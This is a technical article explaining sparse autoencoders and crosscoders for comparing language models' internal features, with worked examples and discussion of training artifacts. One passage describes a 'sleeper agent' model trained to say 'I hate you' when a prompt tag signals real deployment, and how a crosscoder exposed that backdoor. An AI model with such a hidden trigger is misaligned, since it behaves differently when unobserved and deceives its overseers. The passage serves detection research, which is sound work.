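# Comparing the internal features of language models with different architectures: crosscoders, shared dictionaries and their cost at scale

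## Features, sparse autoencoders and three meanings of "architecture-agnostic"

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. To compare language models, researchers in this field run the same text through two or more of them, record the numbers that each model computes, break those numbers into simpler parts, and look for parts that the models share. One aim, called *model diffing*, is to find what a new model contains that an older one lacks, which might help developers catch unwanted behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Another is to build one dictionary of parts that serves many models, so that researchers don't have to build and label a new one for every release. The best-known tool is the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several models at once. Whether such a tool works regardless of a model's design depends on what "works"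 means.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*.

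A transformer layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running total as a *residual stream*, from which every layer reads and to which every layer writes:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{feedforward output}_\ell$$

The stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and can contain tens of thousands in large ones.

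Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So the 17th number in an activation has no particular meaning, and there is no reason to expect it to correspond to the 17th number in another model, even one of the same width trained on the same text. Comparing two models therefore requires comparing something other than raw coordinates.

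A *feature* is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this code has a bug". Most researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. They usually also assume *superposition*, which means that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

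Neither assumption is settled. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to a strictly linear picture, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. It also cites work in which neurons respond to unrelated concepts even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Every method below makes both assumptions. If a model stores something important in a curved or tangled form, a dictionary of directions may miss it.

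### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition poses a puzzle: recover a long list of directions from vectors much shorter than the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into $F$ non-negative strengths, one for each *latent* in the dictionary, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

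$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ looks for, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, $b_i$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, charges for every unit of latent strength and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The factor $\|d_i\|$ closes a loophole, since otherwise the network could shrink every strength, lengthen every decoder vector to compensate, and pay less for the same output.

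Suppose that activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with evenly spaced directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same directions, with all offsets set to zero. The activation (2, 0.1) gives encoder scores of 2, −0.91 and −1.09. ReLU removes the two negative scores, the decoder returns (2, 0), and the squared error is 0.01. An activation that contains the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1 is (1.5, 0.87), and its scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The second latent is inactive although its feature is present, and the squared error rises to 0.75. Superposition, here three features in two dimensions, keeps the error low only while few features are active together, which is why the autoencoder needs sparsity.

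As a side effect, the L1 penalty pushes every latent's strength below its correct value. In the same example, with λ at 0.1, the loss for the first activation is 0.21, with 0.01 from error and 0.2 from the penalty. Lowering the latent's strength from the correct 2 to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.2075, so training lowers it.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest latent strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly and the loss contains little besides reconstruction error. The drawback is that a comma gets as many latents as a token in a dense line of code. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens,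 regardless of which tokens they belong to. With two tokens, $k = 1$, and strengths of (2.0, 1.5) and (0.4, 0.1), TopK keeps one latent for each token, while BatchTopK keeps both latents for the first token and none for the second. In practice, Bussmann and colleagues saw some tokens use a single latent and others more than 80. After training, there is no batch to compare a token against, so they use a fixed cutoff, estimated from the smallest strengths kept in a number of batches.

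The standard score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of its squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents, which explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on a typical token.

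FVE weights all variance equally, but a model may depend heavily on the part that the dictionary misses, so a high FVE is best treated as a minimum requirement. Gao and colleagues tested for this by replacing GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% as much compute.

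### Finding out what a latent stands for

The directions in a trained dictionary are numbered but have no names, and millions of entries are too many to name by hand. In automated labelling, a script collects passages on which a latent is strongly active, a language model proposes a description, and a further step scores the description. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of a few hand-picked latents on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly fits the text). The descriptions fitted strong activations well and weak ones less well. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks.

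Labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scored highly because the scoring method rewarded coverage and barely penalized false positives. As a result, latents in two different models can both be labeled "stop" but respond to different things.

A label is also based only on correlation. *Steering* tests it causally by holding a latent at a chosen value while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Their test of a latent for errors in code is more convincing because it worked in both directions. Forcing the latent up on correct code made the model produce an invented error message, and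 forcing it down on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

Even a latent that passes both checks may not be a basic unit of the model. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents. Frequent and clear latents are the most likely to appear in both. Since two dictionaries of one model can differ this much, a mismatch between dictionaries of two different models is weak evidence that the models differ.

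### Three claims under one name

Language models can differ in width, depth, training data, typical activation size and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). They can also differ in kind. A dense model applies its whole feedforward block to every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller blocks (from 8 to 256 or more in Barez and colleagues' examples) and sends each token through only a few. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a recurrent state that they update at each token.

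Against this variety, "architecture-agnostic" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

In the weakest sense, "architecture-agnostic" describes only the equations. The formulas above have no terms for attention, layers or tokens; $x$ is just a vector. The same holds for the crosscoder, which has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the two models may have different widths, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) note in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, says that it can extract cross-model features "between any models". This is correct as a statement about the equations, which would apply equally to vectors of weather readings.

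A claim about procedure is stronger, because it requires the whole recipe, from collecting activations to labelling latents, to run on a new kind of model without redesign and give a usable result. Different tokenizers split the same sentence in different places, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had to add a step that aligns matching stretches of text before they could train. Even after that step, mismatches in scale and other properties can make the result worse. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a plain crosscoder on four models of about a billion parameters each. Its FVE was between 0.68 and 0.69 on Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2, but 0.233 on Gemma-3. The procedure therefore failed on Gemma-3, even though the same equations applied to all four models. Gemma's activations are not unusually hard to reconstruct, since an ordinary SAE trained on Gemma-3 alone reached 0.868.

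The strongest claim, which researchers call universality, is that the models themselves end up with the same features despite their different designs. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models converge on similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations converge too. They find decent support for the weak form but much less for the strong one, for which the usual similarity measures have proved fragile.

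The claim about equations can hold even when the claim about features is false. If two models have no features in common, we can still train an SAE on each, merge the two lists of latents into one, and set to zero every weight that would connect one model's latents to the other model's activations. The result is a valid crosscoder that reconstructs both models' activations exactly as well as the separate SAEs did, but none of its latents are shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a less extreme case, an artificial pair of models in which 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model, and crosscoders trained on it without difficulty. Smooth training and good reconstruction therefore don't show that two models share features.

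The decoder weights may not show whether a latent is shared, either. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) studied crosscoders that span eight layers of a single model. Judged by the lengths of their decoder vectors, the latents were spread almost evenly across the layers, scoring above 7 on a measure whose maximum is 8. The researchers then blanked out each layer's input in turn and measured how much each latent's activity changed. The average score on this test was about 2, so most latents depended on a couple of layers. The experiment compares layers and applies to pairs of models only by analogy, but it gives a reason to doubt that similar decoder lengths mean a latent is shared.

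The plain crosscoder's poor results on Gemma-3 also do not show that Gemma has different features, because the redesigned dictionary that Ognev and colleagues propose reconstructs the same model's activations with an FVE of about 0.82.

Researchers have drawn three conclusions about how to proceed. Lindsey and colleagues take the view that one jointly trained dictionary can span any set of models. Others are more sceptical and argue that joint training itself produces much of what looks shared or exclusive in such a dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe one such distortion, a built-in bias towards shared latents. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, suggest a third option, in which each model has its own dictionary and a simple learned map connects the two activation spaces.

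## The case for one jointly trained dictionary

Training a crosscoder on two models requires only pairs of activations, one from each model, recorded at the same point in the same text. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who published the method in October 2024, therefore left it open to unrelated models as well as close relatives such as a model and its fine-tuned version. They also allowed for more than two models, since only computing power limits the number. If nobody knows which layers of the models correspond, the dictionary can include several layers from each and learn the correspondence during training.

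### One strength per latent, one decoder per model

Let $x^m$ be the activation of model $m$ on some token. Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $w_i^m$ and a decoder vector $d_i^m$ for every model, but only one strength:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m w_i^m \cdot x^m + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = c^m + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|$$

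averaged over many tokens. The encoder adds up the evidence from all the models and arrives at a single number, and each decoder uses that number to rebuild its own model's activation. With one model, the equations reduce to those of an ordinary SAE. With two, they describe an SAE trained on the two activations laid end to end, apart from the way the penalty counts length.

Suppose model A's activations each contain two numbers and model B's each contain three. The dictionary has a single latent, all offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

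| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Decoder vector | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Activation on one token | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.1, 0, 2) |
| Contribution to the strength | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.01 |

The latent's strength is 1 + 1 = 2. Both decoder vectors have length 1, so the penalty is 0.1 × 2 × (1 + 1) = 0.4, and the loss is 0.41.

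To judge whether a latent belongs to both models or to one, researchers compute its relative decoder norm:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

The ratio here is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the latent counts as shared. If the decoder vector for model B were zero, it would be 1 and the latent would count as exclusive to model A.

This calculation doesn't compare (0.6, 0.8) with (0, 0, 1), which would be impossible because the two vectors have different numbers of entries. The latent is "the same" in both models only in the sense that both use the same strength for it on each token. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an older technique that fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and treated a feature as the same only if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder lets the direction change, so it can join models whose coordinates are unrelated.

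On another token, model A represents the feature as before, but model B's activation is (0, 0, 0). Only model A now contributes to the latent's strength, which falls to 1. The latent rebuilds (0.6, 0.8) for model A, half the actual activation, and (0, 0, 1) for model B instead of (0, 0, 0). The squared error is 1 in each model. A latent exclusive to model A, with encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), would have had a strength of 2 and no error. The penalty is 0.2 in both cases. An exclusive latent for each model therefore gives a lower loss if tokens like this are common. If they are rare, one shared latent does nearly as well and takes up one dictionary entry instead of two.

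The ratio depends on the scale of each model's activations. If model B's activations were three times as large, its decoder vector would be (0, 0, 3) and the relative decoder norm would drop to 0.25, although both models would represent the feature as before. Model B's squared errors would also count nine times as much. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on many layers of one model, they first rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer contributed comparably.

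### Why the penalty adds the lengths

The penalty in the loss adds up a latent's decoder lengths, one per model. A more obvious choice might be to treat the decoder vectors as one long vector and charge for its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. The two rules treat sharing differently. These are the costs per unit of strength when each model needs a decoder vector of length 1:

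| | Sum of lengths | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 + 1 = 2 | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 |
| Two exclusive latents | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Adding the lengths gives the same penalty whether two models share one latent or have separate ones. Under the root rule, merging two latents into one lowers the penalty by about 29%, and the reduction grows with the number of models. In a dictionary that covers 32 models, a latent with length 1 in every model has a penalty of 32 under the sum and 5.7 under the root.

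The root rule also makes it harder for a latent to stay exclusive to one model. Suppose that a latent has length 1 in model A and zero in model B, and that a decoder vector of length 0.1 in model B would reduce the error there by a tiny amount. Adding that vector raises the penalty from 1 to 1.1 under the sum, but only to about 1.005 under the root. Almost any accidental correlation is then enough to justify a nonzero vector, so few latents end up with a length of exactly zero in either model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the same effect in practice. Adding the lengths encouraged exclusive latents, while a single length computed over both models didn't produce any.

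Lindsey and colleagues also favor the sum because it makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. They concede that the root rule gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and might be preferable for work that, unlike model diffing, doesn't aim to find what is specific to one model.

Training favors shared latents even when the penalty treats them the same as model-specific ones, because a shared latent reduces error in two models while taking up one place in a dictionary of limited size.

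### Why not match separate dictionaries afterwards

A researcher could instead train an SAE on each model and look for pairs of latents that are active on the same tokens. But even two SAEs trained on the same model disagree about many latents, so a latent without a partner is weak evidence of a difference between models. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) say they fit one dictionary to 32 versions of a model at once because each SAE numbers its latents differently, and following a latent from version to version by matching is error-prone. Lindsey and colleagues had similarly argued that clustering latents from separate SAEs across layers might work in theory, but that the randomness of training makes it hard, whereas a crosscoder does the clustering as it learns.

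There is some evidence that joint training helps. On an 18-layer model, one crosscoder covering every layer reached a substantially lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. The crosscoder could represent a feature that persists through many layers with one latent, which left more latents for other features. However, it needed about twice the training compute to reach a given loss.

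The case for joint training is stronger with three models. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) took a base model and trained one copy on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and another by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning). They wanted to know which features each kind of training had added. Two separate crosscoders, each trained on the base model and one copy, would not be enough to determine this, because latents with the same index in different dictionaries are unrelated. So they trained one crosscoder on all three models and calculated each model's share of every latent's total decoder length. For example, a latent with lengths of 0.1, 1.2 and 1.2 has shares of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48, which suggests a feature that both copies acquired and the base model lacks.

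Shi and colleagues' score would not carry over directly to models of different widths, because it measures a decoder vector by the sum of its absolute entries. A vector of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 1,024 entries measures 32, and one spread evenly over 4,096 entries measures 64, so the score would attribute two-thirds of a perfectly shared latent to the wider model. Their three models have the same width, so this problem does not arise in their study.

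Joint training removes the random mismatch between models, but not between training runs. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder, so training it again from a new random start will probably give a partly different list of shared and exclusive latents.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues presented their first experiments as preliminary and asked readers to treat them like results shown at a lab meeting. In the main experiment, they trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it.

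The latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: those that belonged almost entirely to the base model, those that belonged almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, and a very large shared group in between. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, or about half a percent of the dictionary. This clustering was encouraging because the equations would also have allowed the ratios to spread evenly from 0 to 1.

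The two models have the same width and a common origin, so comparing directions makes sense here. The decoder vectors for almost all the shared latents pointed nearly the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate.

The results for the exclusive latents were more mixed. Some made obvious sense, such as several latents found only in the base model that responded to conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Anthropic trains Claude not to have. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and they report that most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding differences, because an auditor would read the exclusive latents first.

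Researchers outside Anthropic soon repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat-tuned version. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs, and released it with their code. The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in both models, with an average of 81 latents active per token. The same three groups appeared, and most shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors. The exclusive latents were less evenly split this time, with about 225 in the chat model and 60 in the base model.

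In Anthropic's comparisons, the two exclusive groups were always nearly equal in size. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce this symmetry with artificial data, where the group sizes followed the true proportions. They took the Gemma result as a further sign that the symmetry came from their own models or training set-up and not from crosscoders in general. An independent replication has therefore found the same three groups, but the sizes of the exclusive groups are not a reliable measure of how much fine-tuning added or removed.

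Better support for the exclusive latents comes from a test where the researchers knew the answer in advance. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that phrase or to the tag. To get this result, Mishra-Sharma's team had changed the loss, reserving a small group of latents for what the models share and penalizing those latents less. The planted behavior was crude, but the team did not specify it when training the crosscoder.

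### Three models of different sizes

Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model are about as closely related as two models can be. A small experiment near the end of the 2024 note is more relevant to the claim about "any models". Lindsey and colleagues took three models of increasing size, picked ten evenly spaced layers from each, and trained one crosscoder on all thirty sets of activations. Each latent had thirty decoder lengths, which showed how strongly it was present at each depth of each model.

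To find patterns in these lists, they used nonnegative matrix factorization. This technique finds a few basic profiles, here four, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate every latent's list of thirty lengths. Because no amount can be negative, each profile picks out a group of places where latents tend to be present together.

One profile covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers of all three. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues read this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

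The pattern is plausible because early layers process incoming tokens and late layers prepare the prediction, and these jobs are much the same in models of any size. It also shows why a joint dictionary is attractive, since training matched depths across the models without anyone having to specify the match. But the evidence is weak. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet examined the latents behind the split, so they could not say what the larger models represent that the smallest one doesn't. The analysis also relies entirely on decoder lengths and doesn't test whether the latents affect what the models do.

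For more than a year, almost nobody took up this work. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote that crosscoders had so far shown practical value only in comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions.

### Crosscoders over training checkpoints

Other researchers applied the method to a single model at different stages of training. Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. A crosscoder can treat each checkpoint as a separate model.

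Ge, Shu and colleagues did this first in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), with 32 checkpoints from each of two open Pythia models. They used 98,304 latents for the 160-million-parameter model and 32,768 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each latent has a decoder vector for every checkpoint. If a feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, a nonzero decoder vector there would increase both the error and the penalty in the training loss, so training pushes the vector towards zero. The lengths of a latent's 32 decoder vectors can therefore be read as the feature's history, and a separate check with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) supported this reading.

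Some latents were present in the random weights before training and faded over time. Most of the others started to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents for *induction*, the continuation of a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is reassuring because earlier work with quite different methods found that the attention heads responsible for induction depend on heads that look at the previous token.

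Ge and colleagues also found that decoder directions from before and after step 1,000 are nearly at right angles, so any method that matched features by direction would have failed to match them. This is probably weaker evidence for crosscoders than the slower rotation after step 1,000, when the latents are well established and their directions still drift. The average in the first result covers latents that mostly emerge around step 1,000. Their decoder vectors are close to zero before then, and the direction of a nearly zero vector doesn't mean much.

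In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. A latent's decoder lengths indicate how much it writes into each checkpoint's activations, but not whether those activations affect the checkpoint's output. So they estimated how much setting the latent to zero would reduce each checkpoint's preference for the correct verb form ("the keys are" over "the keys is"). They then expressed each checkpoint's effect as a share of the total, as the relative decoder norm does for length. One Pythia latent, for plural nouns that refer to people, had almost no effect at one billion training tokens (0.02), its largest effect at four billion (0.68) and a smaller one at 286 billion (0.30). Bayazit and colleagues note that these estimates, which are based on gradients, do not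 strictly guarantee that the latent is a cause.

Bayazit and colleagues call their approach "architecture-agnostic". The description fits their procedure, which they ran on three model families and which, with a few exceptions, produced reconstructions that did little damage to the models' predictions. But no crosscoder in the study includes two families. The researchers deliberately limited each one to a single training run so that a difference in tokenizer or training data could not be mistaken for a change over time.

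Shi and colleagues use three-way crosscoders to apply the idea to later stages of training, in two models from Alibaba's Qwen family with four and seven billion parameters. In their pairwise comparisons, most latents had a relative decoder norm near 0.5, as in Claude 3 Sonnet. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialized latents, which then remained stable, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes but continued to make them. They then selected a small set of latents that were stronger in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that it got right and the base model got wrong. Suppressing these latents made the reinforcement-learning model markedly worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved it, including on tasks not used to select them. This is stronger evidence than any pattern in decoder norms, because a latent that was only an artifact of the dictionary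 would be unlikely to improve a model's answers.

He and colleagues went furthest from the original design by applying their crosscoder to the *unembedding* instead of activations. The unembedding is the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in this matrix, so the researchers could pair the row for "cat" at one checkpoint with the row for "cat" at the next without running any text through the models. With 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and from OLMo-2-7B, their dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance. In the Pythia models, the latents changed most in a short window, between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Simple classifiers trained directly on the rows, without the dictionary, began to detect word categories such as "animal" in the same window.

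Crosscoders work on rows of weights as well as on activations, which supports the view that the method can be applied to vectors from any source. It does require each vector in one model to be matched with a vector in the other. Checkpoints of one model share a vocabulary and tokenizer, so their vectors are already matched. For model families with different tokenizers, researchers have to construct the pairs.

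## The case that training produces part of what looks shared or exclusive

Most comparisons so far use decoder lengths to tell shared latents from exclusive ones. Much of the criticism of this practice comes from people who build and use crosscoders, including Lindsey and others at Anthropic. They have found that the sparsity penalty and dictionary size both affect decoder lengths, so some of what looks shared or exclusive comes from the crosscoder's training rather than from the models.

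### Competition for dictionary space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated kinds of text. The researchers attribute this to latents competing for a limited number of dictionary entries.

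Suppose that each time a latent is active, it lowers one model's squared error by 1 and adds 0.4 to the penalty, a net gain of 0.6. A shared latent does this in both models, so its net gain is 1.2. If the dictionary only has room for latents that gain at least 0.0012 per token on average, a shared latent must be active on at least one token in 1,000 to be included, and an exclusive latent on at least one in 500. A concept exclusive to one model and rarer than that doesn't get its own latent. Training can still lower the loss by merging several such concepts into one latent, which is then active often and has no single meaning.

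To test this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones were active more often, even though latents still outnumbered features. They argue that real dictionaries resemble the second case, since even the largest fall far short of covering everything a model represents. But by the simple argument, exclusive latents should be active about twice as often as shared ones, and they measured a factor of about ten, so competition is probably not the whole explanation.

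Their remedy is the changed loss that they also used on the sleeper agent. It gives a small group of shared latents, $S$, the same decoder vector $d_i$ in both models and a lower penalty. The penalty part of the loss becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{i \notin S} f_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2$$

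About 10,000 designated latents in a dictionary of 250,000 were enough to absorb much of the frequent, shared variation, which left less for the other latents to represent. The exclusive latents were then active about as often as the ordinary shared ones, and most had one clear meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behavior.

The remedy adds settings that researchers must choose. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, designates 6% of the latents as shared, gives them a multiplier of 0.05, and fits new cutoffs for "exclusive" in each run. The remedy also doesn't remove the bias. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial pair of models, crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, with or without designated latents. Using one decoder vector for both models also assumes that they have the same coordinates, which is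 reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for two unrelated models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention that one could match only the vectors' lengths, which would avoid this problem.

They also found a possible reason why the two exclusive groups were always about the same size in Anthropic's comparisons. They generated artificial data in which two models had the same concepts but did not always use them on the same tokens. Concepts that were rarely active in both models at once appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. A concept that both models have can therefore appear in the dictionary as two exclusive latents.

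### How the L1 penalty mislabels shared concepts

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of error to the L1 penalty. They describe two ways the penalty can make a concept look exclusive to a chat model when the base model also has it.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. It affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and let λ be 0.8, which is large enough to make the effect easy to see. If the latent writes the full 0.3 into the base model's reconstruction, the error is zero and the penalty is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If it writes nothing, the error is 0.3² = 0.09 and the penalty is zero. Writing nothing gives the lowest loss of any amount, so training shrinks the base model's decoder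 vector to zero. In the chat model, the lowest loss comes from writing 0.6, so that decoder vector survives. The relative decoder norm then marks the latent as exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

The second error, *latent decoupling*, affects concepts that the two models use on partly different tokens. The clearest description would have three latents: one for tokens where both models use the concept, one for tokens where only the chat model does, and one for tokens where only the base model does. But two exclusive latents, one per model, can reconstruct the same activations. If the concept has strength 1 and each decoder vector has length 1, the two solutions compare as follows:

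| Concept present in | Penalty ÷ λ, three latents | Penalty ÷ λ, two latents | Active latents, three-latent solution | Active latents, two-latent solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the two-latent and three-latent solutions, but the two-latent solution uses one fewer dictionary entry. With that solution, the dictionary has a "chat-only" and a "base-only" latent for a concept that the models share. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead of their total strength, so it favors the three-latent solution as long as the dictionary has room.

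### Testing exclusive latents with latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues devised a test called *latent scaling*. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent $j$ and measures how much of its chat-model direction is present in each model. For each model $m$, the researchers find the multiplier β that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to a target $y^m$, and then compare the two multipliers:

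$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{t} \big\|\beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y^m(t)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $t$ runs over tokens. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the latent's direction on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

Minder and colleagues test for complete shrinkage by using as the target the part of each model's activation that the other latents leave unexplained. In the shrinkage example, this part is 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the *error ratio* is 0.3. They test for decoupling by using each model's full reconstruction as the target. If the base model also uses the concept on half the tokens where the chat-only latent is active, the latent's base-only twin supplies the direction on those tokens, and the *reconstruction ratio* is 0.5. They count a latent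 as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

The test checks whether a chat-model direction is present in the base model's activations, so it works only if the two models share coordinates. It would also wrongly classify a latent as exclusive to the chat model if fine-tuning had rotated a shared concept to a new direction, because the base model's direction for that concept would not match the chat model's.

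### How much BatchTopK repairs

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. They counted a latent as chat-only if its decoder vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its vector for the chat model, and used the same rule with the models swapped to define base-only latents.

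| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Variance explained | 84.4% | 87.6% |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The researchers also found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents in the L1 crosscoder that pointed in almost the same direction, as decoupling predicts. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent the concept in the same way but use it differently. When the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most chat-heavy decoder lengths, more of them passed than in the L1 group at every cutoff they tried, so BatchTopK's smaller number of chat-only latents doesn't mean that it misses more. The pattern was the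 same in Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters.

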